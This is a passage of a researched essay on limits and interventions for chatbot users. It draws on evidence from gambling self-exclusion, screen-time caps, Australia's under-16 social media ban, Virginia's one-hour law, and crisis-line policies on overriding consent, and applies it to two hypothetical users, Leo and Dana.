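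Companies can also make a compulsory limit optional in practice by granting exceptions. *What do they say they are doing?*, a study of Swedish gambling companies' plans for protecting customers, found that companies often let people exceed their limits if they said they could afford to spend more. Someone who is losing control may well say that, and a company that depends on its biggest spenders has little incentive to question it.

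### Self-exclusion

Gamblers who no longer trust themselves to keep to any limit can ban themselves from gambling. Sweden introduced a national scheme called Spelpaus, or "gambling break", in January 2019. One request shuts a person out of nearly all licensed gambling for one, three, six or twelve months. About 19,900 people joined in the first month and more than 41,000 by September, according to *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*.

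Far more people exclude themselves from gambling than the low uptake of voluntary limits would suggest. In *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, Håkansson and Komzia (2023) surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year and found that 9% had excluded themselves at some point. The respondents came from a market research company's web panel, so the figure may not hold for all Swedish gamblers. Still, quite a few people seem willing to accept a strict limit once they decide they have a problem.

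Germany's register grew from 84,127 exclusions in July 2021 to 238,069 in November 2023, and 96% of the later total were self-exclusions. Part of the increase came from extending the scheme to amusement arcades and other venues. But Germany had also made joining less daunting by cutting the minimum ban from a year to three months and no longer requiring people to prove they had recovered before they could return. They still have to apply to return and then wait a week.

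German gambling sites must also show a "panic button" that locks the player out for 24 hours. It takes a single press, so a player who thinks clearly for only a moment during a bad night can still use it.

However, some people gamble despite the bans. In an earlier Swedish survey, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, 38% of people who had excluded themselves said they had done so. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, which used patient records from a Swedish clinic, suggests that people usually get round the ban through unlicensed websites, which the scheme doesn't cover. Patients who got round the ban were also more likely to have other psychiatric conditions.

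About six in ten people in the survey reported no gambling during their ban. Some would have managed this without a ban, because people who ban themselves have already decided to stop. A fair test of the ban's effect would compare them with equally determined people who had no such scheme.

Marionneau and colleagues cite Canadian data that have a similar problem. In those data, people who set limits they couldn't exceed cut their spending more than people who set flexible ones, but the first group may have been more serious about cutting down.

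### What carries over to chatbots

Gambling limits are fairly easy to judge because gambling losses are measured in money. A gambler who loses €500 less is €500 better off, but spending an hour less with a chatbot may be good, bad or neither for the user.

For Dana, time away could be a badly misleading measure. In the Norwegian trial, a longer absence after a break counted as a success, but her silence after a forced pause wouldn't show that she was safe. Nothing in the gambling research supports cutting her off, although the phone-call trial gives some support to putting her in touch with a person.

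The evidence is more useful for Leo. It suggests that his chatbot should start with a sensible bedtime already filled in, rather than ask him to set one, and should make him wait before a later time takes effect. A 90-second pause would probably achieve little, but a 15-minute one might get him to bed on some nights, though only while the chatbot kept using it.

All this assumes that the user doesn't open another app. Gamblers who switch need a site that will take their money, and a government can block the payment. Many chatbots are free, so there is no payment to block. But someone attached to a particular companion chatbot may be less willing to replace it than a gambler is to try a different slot machine.

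A German-style limit across all chatbots would need a central register of who uses them and when, which is much more sensitive than a list of deposits. It would also miss any service that refused to join. If the Swedish clinic's findings apply here, users with other psychiatric conditions would be more likely to seek out such a service. Leo's mother could avoid the register by setting a limit on the phone itself, which would cover every app on it. An adult in Dana's position usually has nobody to do that for her, and if one service locks her out, the next one she tries may not show her a hotline number.

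## Do enforced time limits work? Evidence from games and social media

Governments and companies have tried to limit people's time on games and social media, much as a chatbot service might limit Leo's. A study of such a limit can measure how much time people spend on the limited service, whether they move that time to another account or app, and whether they end up better off. Time on the limited service is the easiest to record, but a drop in it doesn't prove that people benefited.

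### Limits that people choose

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a large experiment on limits that adults set for themselves. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

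A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily time limit for any program on their phone. When the time ran out, the phone closed the program. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Some participants could get extra time, either immediately or after a wait of up to 20 minutes, while others could get none.

Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of the group set one low enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six programs 22 minutes (16%) less a day than people who had no access to limits. In the final week, the difference was still 19 minutes a day.

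That result is much better than the one in the Finnish gambling trial, where prompts to set a limit left losses unchanged. One likely reason is that the surveys guided participants through choosing limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have had less effect. Participants had also volunteered for a study of their phone use, so they may have been unusually willing to cut down.

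The researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour of use they gave up over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, apparently because cutting back for a while made it easier to keep using the programs less.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use. They treat the 22 minutes removed by the limits as time people had not wanted to spend, and then add the effect of habit. In their model, an extra minute a day for three weeks adds about 0.34 minutes a day over the next three weeks, 0.10 over the three after that, and so on, or about half a minute in total. The extra use strengthens later habits in the same way, so the long-run effect is roughly

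1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

times the immediate one. The full calculation gives 48 minutes a day. It depends on simplifying assumptions, including that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. If they removed only part of it, the true figure would be higher.

The excess also varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single cap for everyone would therefore restrict many people who have little to gain from it.

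Everyone in the experiment was 18 or older, and the results were similar for participants under 30. But the researchers suspect that teenagers may be less interested in such tools because they may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them, so Leo might not want a limit.

### Apps that make people wait

Some apps rely on a much smaller obstacle. One Sec makes people pause for a few seconds before a chosen app opens and then asks whether they still want it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) reports on 280 users over six weeks. They backed out of 36% of their attempts to open the chosen app, and they tried to open it 37% less often in the sixth week than in the first. However, all of them had chosen to install One Sec, which Riedel developed, and the study had no comparison group.

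The idea behind such apps is that temptation may fade within seconds or minutes, so a wait lets people decide more calmly without locking them out when they have a good reason to continue. Allcott and colleagues point out that people may abandon a limit they can never relax, but a limit they can relax instantly may have little effect. They are comparing waiting times in an experiment to see which works best.

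Gamblers mostly resumed play soon after a forced 90-second break. But a pause before Leo opens his chatbot may work better if he has chosen it.

### Limits that people can dismiss

In 2023 TikTok gave every user under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. Teenagers who reach the limit can enter a passcode and keep watching. Average use among teenagers fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in October 2024, after a faulty redaction in a Kentucky lawsuit exposed them.

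The documents also show that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in the company. TikTok said the lawsuit quoted misleadingly from outdated documents. Still, the figures suggest that a company can advertise a limit that barely reduces use.

Teenagers who never asked for a limit differ from adults who volunteered for a study, so the gap between 1.4% at TikTok and 16% in the American experiment doesn't measure the value of stricter enforcement. But earlier research reviewed in *SwitchTube* (2026) found that tools generally cut screen time more when they enforced limits more strictly or made them harder to get round. Apple's Screen Time, by contrast, lets people easily ignore their own limits.

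### Compulsory limits on games

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea's "Cinderella law" barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and early morning. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, cite an analysis suggesting that the law did not reduce playing time. That analysis relied on young people's self-reports, and people can misjudge how long they play. After repealing the law, South Korea kept a scheme that lets parents or young players ask companies to block chosen hours, which is closer to a locked default or a precommitment.

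China has gone much further. From November 2019, game companies had to stop under-18s from playing for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues tested whether the 2019 rule reduced heavy gaming, which they defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week. Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, gave them records of seven billion hours of play in China from the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after it. The share of player profiles with heavy play in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. It rose more in several other countries over the same period, so the researchers don't think the rule increased heavy gaming. They also found no reduction after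 the 2021 change, or when they followed 10,000 individual players through the 2019 change.

However, the records don't give anyone's age. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors accounted for the same share of heavy play in Unity's records, a rule that stopped all heavy play by minors would have lowered the share of heavy players from 0.77% to about 0.72%. By comparison, before the rule began, heavy play was about 1.6 times as common in the heaviest week as in the lightest.

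Tencent's figure dates from after the rule took effect, so the earlier share may have been higher. Even so, the study would probably have missed a large fall among teenagers. Unity's records also come mainly from small developers, which may have found it harder to check ages. Teenagers may have moved to these developers' games from those of large companies that complied. Zendle and colleagues consider an ineffective rule the most plausible explanation for their results, but the data would look much the same if the rule had worked well.

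### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. The law bans accounts rather than limiting time, but it tests whether companies can enforce an age rule. Children and parents face no penalty. Companies that systematically fail to comply risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and the government plans to double the maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

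Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed families just before the ban and again three months later, when the sample was around 1,000 parents and children (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. But many platforms can be used without an account, and the share who used any restricted platform fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

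Many children hadn't needed to evade anything. When eSafety asked those who still had accounts why, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Some (37.1%) said they had listed their age as 16 or over.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found similarly little change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s continued to use restricted platforms. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. Some adolescents reported using fake accounts or other people's accounts.

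A July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 suggests that the problem lasted beyond the first few months. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 57 of them had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. They reported about as much daily use as a different group had in February 2024.

These studies show that many platforms enforced the ban poorly, but they provide much less evidence about how actually losing access would affect teenagers. The effects may also grow if children stop expecting one another to be online. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who agreed that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the ban to 74.0% afterwards. The share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%.

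A limit on a companion chatbot is less likely to benefit from such a change. Leo may use Instagram because his friends are there, but his conversations with a chatbot don't depend on whether his friends use one. That weakens one argument for restricting all teenagers together rather than Leo alone.

### Virginia's one-hour default

Virginia chose a time limit instead of a ban. Its law requires social media platforms to limit users under 16 to one hour a day unless a parent consents to more, so teenagers can't change the limit themselves. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 February (Kalau, 2026). Eight weeks is too short to show much about the law's effect on teenagers.

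NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had challenged the law on First Amendment free speech grounds. It argues that a limit on social media also limits what young people can read, watch and say there, even when that content is lawful or valuable. In MediaPost's *Tech Industry Battles Virginia Over Social Media Time Limits* (2026), NetChoice says the law curtails minors' "core First Amendment activities". The state's attorney general replies that social media is addictive and harmful to children, as MediaPost's *Virginia Renews Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026) reports.

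The judge thought NetChoice was likely to win. In August a divided federal appeals court also refused to let Virginia enforce the limit, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). One appeals judge had doubts about both the state's role and the one-hour limit, and told Virginia's lawyer that the provision had a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

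Other appeals courts have been more willing to accept restrictions. One ruled that Ohio can require a parent's consent before anyone under 16 uses social media (Stan, 2026, *US court rules Ohio can restrict children’s use of social media*). Another rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law (Reason, 2026, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media*). Ohio's rule is in one way stricter than Virginia's, because a teenager whose parents refuse consent doesn't get even an hour. The constitutional question is therefore still open, and even a law that gives parents the final say may fail.

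This doesn't prevent a company from setting its own limit, because the First Amendment restricts governments. A ruling on free speech is also not evidence of whether a one-hour daily limit would have helped anyone.

### Where the time goes

When a limit works on one app, people may switch to another. In the American experiment, the chosen limits reduced use of the limited apps by 22 minutes a day, but about 12 of those minutes moved to other apps on the same phone. Participants also reported spending about four more minutes a day on the limited services through other devices, although that estimate is less certain. Total phone time therefore fell by about 10 minutes a day, and total screen time by perhaps only six.

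The paid group showed no detectable shift to other apps, even though it gave up more time. Allcott and colleagues don't know why the two groups differed. Limits may have restricted one tempting app while leaving others available, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

After Australia banned social media for under-16s, children there reported using messaging services and online games more often. The share using Pinterest, which eSafety had not classed as a restricted platform, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. But most children kept using social media, so they had little need for a replacement.

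Parents also seemed to know less about what their children were doing. The share who were unaware that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% three months after it began. The survey can't prove that the ban caused this. But if Leo moved to a second chatbot to avoid a cap, his mother might have less chance of noticing that something was wrong.

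### Why fewer minutes may not improve wellbeing

Even when people cut their screen time, they may not feel much better. In the American experiment, people who received payments cut their use by almost an hour a day, and their average wellbeing score rose by 0.09 standard deviations. On the scale used earlier for nudges, a random person from this group would score higher than one from the comparison group about 52.5% of the time. For people with limits, the rise was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from no effect.

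The clearest gains were in concentration and avoiding distraction. Allcott and colleagues found no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. But people in both groups were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones, the outcome that matters most for Leo. A general wellbeing score or a count of minutes can miss a benefit like this.

The Australian evidence is harder to interpret because most children had barely changed their social media use. After three months, most reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% said the restrictions had not affected them, but this doesn't show that giving up social media has no benefit. A few children who noticed an effect missed the entertainment or felt less connected, while others felt safer or under less pressure to be online.

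Time spent online is a poor guide to harm, partly because an hour online can replace very different things. If Leo stops chatting and sleeps, he may be much better off, but if he lies awake worrying, he may be worse off. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that current evidence does not support a simple link between screen time and harm. They consider the teenager's vulnerability and exposure to harmful content more important.

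Surveys that find heavy users feel worse than light users can also mislead, because distress may lead people to spend more time online. For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 young Australians shortly before the ban. Those who had used social media, or had started younger, reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But each difference accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in symptoms, and a single survey can't show which came first. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the same researchers' plan to follow young people's mental health over time, which should give a better answer.

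Heavy use isn't always a sign of a problem. Zendle and colleagues cite interviews in which people with gaming problems said games got in the way of the life they wanted, while committed esports players described gaming as part of the life they wanted. Both groups might play for the same number of hours. For someone who writes long stories with a chatbot, the writing may likewise be part of the life they want.

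### What a two-hour cap would do for Leo

Leo chats for four hours a day, so a two-hour cap he couldn't avoid would cut his time with that chatbot by two hours. If he spent half of those two hours on other apps, as the American adults with limits did with the time they cut, he would spend one hour less on his phone each day. This is only a rough estimate, because those adults chose their limits and cut much less time.

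But the company would first have to know that he is 15. If companies failed to check ages properly, the chatbot time limits in Adam's Law would face the same difficulty as Australia's ban. He could also get round the cap by opening a second account or using another chatbot.

A daily cap might not improve his sleep, because it doesn't control when he chats, and he could save his two hours for midnight. A night-time limit avoids that problem, but if he chats because he can't sleep, it may just leave him awake with nothing to do.

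The kind of limit the middle view recommends has the best evidence of those tested here, although that evidence comes from adults. Leo would set the limit himself, and any change he made would not take effect until the next day. He and his mother should judge it by how he sleeps, because he could halve his chatbot use and still be exhausted.

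## Does overriding consent save lives? Evidence from crisis lines

For decades, crisis lines have had to decide what a listener should do when a caller seems about to die and refuses help. In the United States, counsellors on the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline must, as a last resort, send emergency services even if the caller doesn't agree. Samaritans, which takes calls across the UK and Ireland, leaves the decision to adult callers who are able to make it. Trans Lifeline, an American line whose operators are all trans, won't call emergency services unless the caller asks.

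### How the 988 Lifeline decides

The 988 number replaced an older hotline in July 2022, and more than 200 local centres answer it. By July 2026 it had received more than 23 million calls, texts and chats, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

Every 988 Lifeline centre must follow the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), under which counsellors ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. 988 Lifeline's accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages by text.

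If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor asks about their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act on it, and anything holding them back. Risk is imminent if the counsellor believes the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts.

Even then, the counsellor starts with "active engagement" rather than calling an ambulance. Active engagement means building enough of a connection that the person helps to plan their own safety. The counsellor must then look for the least invasive measure that would work, much as English law requires for people who lack capacity. That measure might be a written safety plan, a relative who can come over, or a mobile team of mental health workers.

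Counsellors may send emergency services without consent only if this fails because the person can't or won't act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already under way. In either case, the policy requires them to do it.

A supervisor must be available at all hours, and the centre has to confirm that the responders reached the person. Afterwards, a supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a gentler approach would have worked. The review form also prompts staff to check whether the person had a psychiatric advance directive. The guide calls this accountability "essential when an individual's right to choose is taken away".

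988 Lifeline (2024) justifies dispatch by its primary mission, preventing the suicide of the people who use it. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, traces the hotline's guidelines on imminent risk to findings by Brian Mishara and colleagues, who monitored calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. They found 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor began no rescue.

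Dana's two sentences would not lead to a dispatch under this policy. Not wanting to wake up suggests a desire to die, but it doesn't establish intent or capability, so a 988 counsellor would have to ask about both.

### How often counsellors override a refusal

The 988 Lifeline tells callers that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and that over half of those dispatches happen with the caller's consent. Drapeau, who works for the organisation that runs the line, says that between mid-2019 and September 2023, the centres that reported data answered about 3.1 million calls and sent emergency services for about 58,200 of them, or 1.9%.

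| Outcome of the dispatch | Number | Share of dispatches |
|---|---|---|
| The caller agreed | 26,904 | 46% |
| The caller did not agree | 23,683 | 41% |
| Responders could not find the caller, and consent is unknown | about 7,600 | 13% |

"Over half" is therefore true only if the last group is left out. Roughly one call in 130 ended in a dispatch without consent. If that rate has held for the more than 15 million calls since the launch, there have been more than 100,000 such dispatches. The involuntary category includes people who were medically unable to agree, so not all of those callers refused.

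These figures are rough because reporting was mostly voluntary and centres kept records differently. Centres also seem to have applied different thresholds for dispatch. In a 2007 sample from four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so what happened to a caller may have depended heavily on who answered. The figures also leave out texts and chats, which are closer to what Dana is doing. At Crisis Text Line, a separate text service, clinical supervisors decide when to send help without consent.

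### Two organisations that leave the choice to the caller

Samaritans tells callers, "You are the expert on your own life." Volunteers can't see a caller's number, and callers don't have to give a name. This approach is partly practical, because Samaritans believes that people who feel safe are more likely to be open about their feelings. It is also moral, because Samaritans holds that people have a right to find their own solution and that telling them what to do takes responsibility away from them.

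Samaritans makes exceptions for callers who can't protect themselves. Volunteers may pass on what they know about an adult who doesn't understand the risks, can't remember the situation they are in, or loses consciousness during the call. The safeguarding policy covers everyone under 18. Inner South West London Samaritans' *Privacy Statement* adds exceptions for bomb warnings, court orders and threats to volunteers. Even when an exception applies, the volunteer can send an ambulance only if the caller has said where they are.

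This is close to the middle view. An adult who understands the danger and still intends to die keeps control of the decision, and volunteers go on listening. But Samaritans does impose one measure on competent adults. Its London branch may limit access for people who call very often, so that others can get through. Callers whose access is limited hear a message explaining how to discuss the support they need. A chatbot has no queue, so capping Dana's hours would need a different justification.

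Trans Lifeline goes further. According to its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, operators contact the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to someone else, or if child abuse laws require it. The organisation argues that forced rescue can worsen the problems that make trans people suicidal. Police may mistreat the caller. A young person's family may find out that they are trans and throw them out. A poor caller can lose their home because of a hospital bill, and a record of commitment can make it harder to get gender-affirming surgery.

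Trans Lifeline argues that callers talk more freely, including about suicide, once they know nobody will come to their door. It reports better results from this approach but gives no figures. In *The Problem With 988* (2024), it calls for all crisis lines to end non-consensual intervention.

### What happens to callers at imminent risk

Madelyn Gould and colleagues came closest to observing the decision itself, in a 2016 study that Drapeau summarises. At eight centres, 132 counsellors filled in a form after every call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk, for a total of 491 calls. On 39% of these calls, the counsellor thought the risk fell enough during the conversation that a rescue wasn't needed. Emergency services went to 19% of callers with their cooperation and to 25% without it. Others agreed to something less invasive, such as going to hospital with a friend.

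Conversation was less effective when an attempt had already begun. In only about 10% of the 99 such calls, the risk fell far enough without emergency services. About 30% of these callers still agreed to emergency help.

So a trained person can often get agreement from someone who, like Dana, has just refused a phone number. But the counsellors were judging their own calls, and the study had no comparison group of similar callers who weren't sent help. We therefore can't infer from it how many of the people who received help against their will would otherwise have died.

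Other research on crisis lines doesn't fill that gap. A 2026 review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found nine studies of telephone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* cites a study in which suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower after 988's launch than expected without it. Both results concern crisis lines as a whole, and about 98% of calls involve no dispatch, so most of any benefit probably comes from the conversation.

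Referrals are a weaker kind of help. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes an earlier study by Gould and colleagues in which about 42% of 654 callers followed through on a counsellor's referral to health care. The reviewers rated that study at high risk of bias, but it suggests that many people don't act on a referral even when a counsellor makes it, and a referral card on a screen is unlikely to do better.

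### Does the threat of rescue keep people silent?

Drapeau reports a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% were concerned that if they called 988, the line would send the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. These outcomes are far less common than the fears, but a person deciding whether to call doesn't know the odds. 988 Lifeline itself accepts that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people.

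Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 trans people in 2015. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they would feel unsafe calling one in a crisis. Respondents rated their comfort with various emergency workers on a scale of 1 to 5, and police officers scored lowest, between 1 and 2. About a quarter said they had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. That seems too high given that only 30% had called a hotline, unless many of the calls went elsewhere or other people made them. Trans Lifeline also campaigns against forced rescue, so its survey may have disproportionately reached people who had reason to dislike the practice.

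Neither survey shows that anyone concealed suicidal thoughts, but Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 psychotherapy clients who had hidden such thoughts from their therapists why they had done so. Seventy percent mentioned practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more honest if that threat were smaller and the therapist explained what would trigger it. The sample was small and included only people who had hidden suicidal thoughts, so the study shows a motive for concealment but not how common it is.

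This matters because we can see the people a policy rescues but not those it deters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line sends help without consent to 1,000 callers a year and saves 20 who would have died. Suppose the same policy keeps 10,000 others from calling. If calling would have saved one in 500 of them, the policy loses as many lives as it saves. Nobody has measured how many lives such a policy saves or loses. Contacts with 988 rose by 11.5% between early 2025 and early 2026, which is evidence against a widespread move away from the service, but that total doesn't show how many people stayed away.

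Some of this deterrence seems avoidable. In *Voices from the Field* (Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues, 2026), a working group of American emergency and crisis-line staff criticises "passive consent", in which staff tell callers about a transfer without asking and treat staying on the line as agreement. The group recommends explaining the transfer, asking permission where possible, and staying with the caller until the next person answers.

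### What hospitalisation does in borderline cases

After a dispatch, the person is often taken to an emergency room, where a doctor decides whether to keep them in hospital. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied what happens after this decision in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

Somebody, most often a relative or friend, reports that a person is dangerous to themselves or others. If an official finds the report serious enough, police take the person to hospital. A doctor there can commit them for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay. Doctors committed 78% of the people they evaluated.

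Comparing those people with the 22% who went home would be misleading, because doctors tend to keep the sickest patients. But which doctor a patient saw was close to random, and some doctors committed patients much more readily than others. The researchers used that difference as a natural experiment.

Suppose one doctor commits 90 of every 100 patients and another commits 60. If their patients are alike on average, about 30 in every 100 are judgement calls, people whom the first doctor would keep and the second would release. Now suppose that 0.3 more of every 100 patients die among those the first doctor sees. If commitment is the only reason for the difference, it must come from those 30 people, so the effect on each of them is

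0.3 ÷ 30 = 0.01

or one percentage point. Those inputs are invented, but the answer matches the study's estimate. For judgement calls, commitment raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It raised the risk of a charge for a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 3.3%. Both risks nearly doubled.

Disruption may explain part of this. In judgement-call cases, people whom doctors committed earned less afterwards, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time. Someone who suddenly misses several days of work can lose their job. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in whether people took their medication or used outpatient care, so the stay seems to have had few lasting benefits to offset the losses.

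*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* warns against concluding that commitment does more harm than good in general. The result is for judgement calls, the patients about whom doctors would disagree, who made up about 43% of the people evaluated. It doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would commit, and they may be the ones commitment saves. The study also covers only adults under 65 in one county, and only each person's first evaluation.

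The method depends on the doctor affecting the outcome only through the decision to commit. If the doctors who commit readily also give worse care in other ways, the researchers would attribute the harm from that care to the hospital stay. They spend much of the paper defending this assumption. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* welcomes the result, while deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, wants the paper retracted. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary. They also count suicides and overdoses together, and some of the overdoses were probably accidents.

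For a crisis line or a chatbot service, the study's most important limit is that everyone in it had already been through the emergency room, including the people whom doctors released. The comparison can't show whether bringing people to the emergency room saved lives or led to deaths. It does show that a service can't assume people are safer once they have been admitted to hospital, and it suggests that a mistaken dispatch may be more serious than an inconvenience.

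Earlier studies provide weaker evidence for a similar conclusion. Emanuel and colleagues cite one in which patients who experienced their admission as coercive were more likely to attempt suicide later. Those patients may have been more ill or more hopeless to begin with.

### Short crises and the value of delay

The best argument for overriding a refusal is that the wish to die often passes. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* describes suicidal crises as changeable, with periods of acute intensity that last a limited time. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had first thought of that attempt ten minutes or less before making it. Emanuel and colleagues cite this study to claim that most suicides follow very brief premeditation, but interviews with 82 survivors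 can't support such a broad claim. Still, for many people, getting through a short period may be enough.

Follow-up studies support this. Richard Seiden (1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one well-known American site between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, so most had not gone on to die by suicide elsewhere.

Barriers at such sites also save lives. Jane Pirkis and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of them and found that deaths at the protected sites fell by 86%. Deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%, so some people went elsewhere. But the nearby sites started with fewer deaths, and across the cities studied, deaths by the same method fell by 28%. Those figures don't count people who may have died by other methods.

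Barriers and hospital stays both stop people from acting on a wish to die, but a hospital stay can also do harm. A commitment lasts for days and affects the rest of the person's life. It can involve the police, create a record or lead to the loss of a job. A barrier has none of these effects, and it works without anyone having to judge who is in danger. The evidence on delay therefore favours measures that get a person through the dangerous period while disturbing little else, and gives much less support to long or public ones.

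A forced chatbot pause blocks only the conversation, so it is not a barrier in this sense. That conversation may be what is getting Dana through the night. If so, a pause would remove the delay instead of creating it.

Short crises also make it harder to know when to act. Drapeau quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who warned that the word "imminence" casts "a spell of certitude where none exists", because risk can change from one minute to the next. A counsellor who stays on the line can notice the change, but police responding to a message from twenty minutes earlier may arrive too late or after the crisis has passed.

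### What a chatbot has, and what it lacks

A 988 counsellor has training in suicide risk and can hear hesitation, slurred speech or someone else in the room. The centre must seek a formal relationship with its nearest emergency dispatcher and find out what alternatives to the police exist locally. A supervisor must also review the decision to override consent. A chatbot has none of this by default. Its operator may not know which city Dana is in or whether it has a mobile crisis team, and no outside rule like 988's requires the company to ask afterwards whether a gentler measure would have worked.

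On the other hand, Dana is already talking to the chatbot. She doesn't have to find the courage to call or wait for a volunteer, and the chatbot can stay with her until morning. It may also have months of her messages, which could show that she has written the same two sentences many times and then gone to bed, or that she has never written anything like them before. They could also include the safety plan she made on a better day and the name of a friend she would accept help from.

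Crisis line workers rarely know this much about a caller, partly by design. Samaritans volunteers shred their notes after each call to help callers feel safe. If a service uses Dana's old messages to protect her, she has a reason to write less.

Like a good counsellor in the first five minutes, then, the chatbot should ask Dana directly about thoughts of suicide and whether she has already harmed herself, and keep talking to her while it brings in a trained person. That person should join the same conversation, so that she doesn't have to dial a number or start her story again. The evidence for this first contact is much better than for anything that comes after it, and the burden on Dana is small even if she didn't want it.

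The chatbot should not send the police on its own. If the counsellor learns that Dana has already harmed herself, or is about to and can't be persuaded to accept help, 988's policy would require the counsellor to send emergency help. Samaritans would ask whether she is still able to decide for herself. The research doesn't settle which policy is right. The crisis may be short, which is a reason to send someone, since Dana can't reconsider if she is dead. But the findings on hospitalisation favour sending a mobile crisis team or a friend instead of the police wherever either can reach her in time.

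The service should tell Dana whatever rule it adopts before she needs it, in a sentence or two and not in the terms of service. She could then decide what to write knowing who might read it. Some people in her position would write less, but if Blanchard and Farber's clients are any guide, others would write more, because people often imagine a worse response than the service would give.

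## What happens when a chatbot interrupts its user

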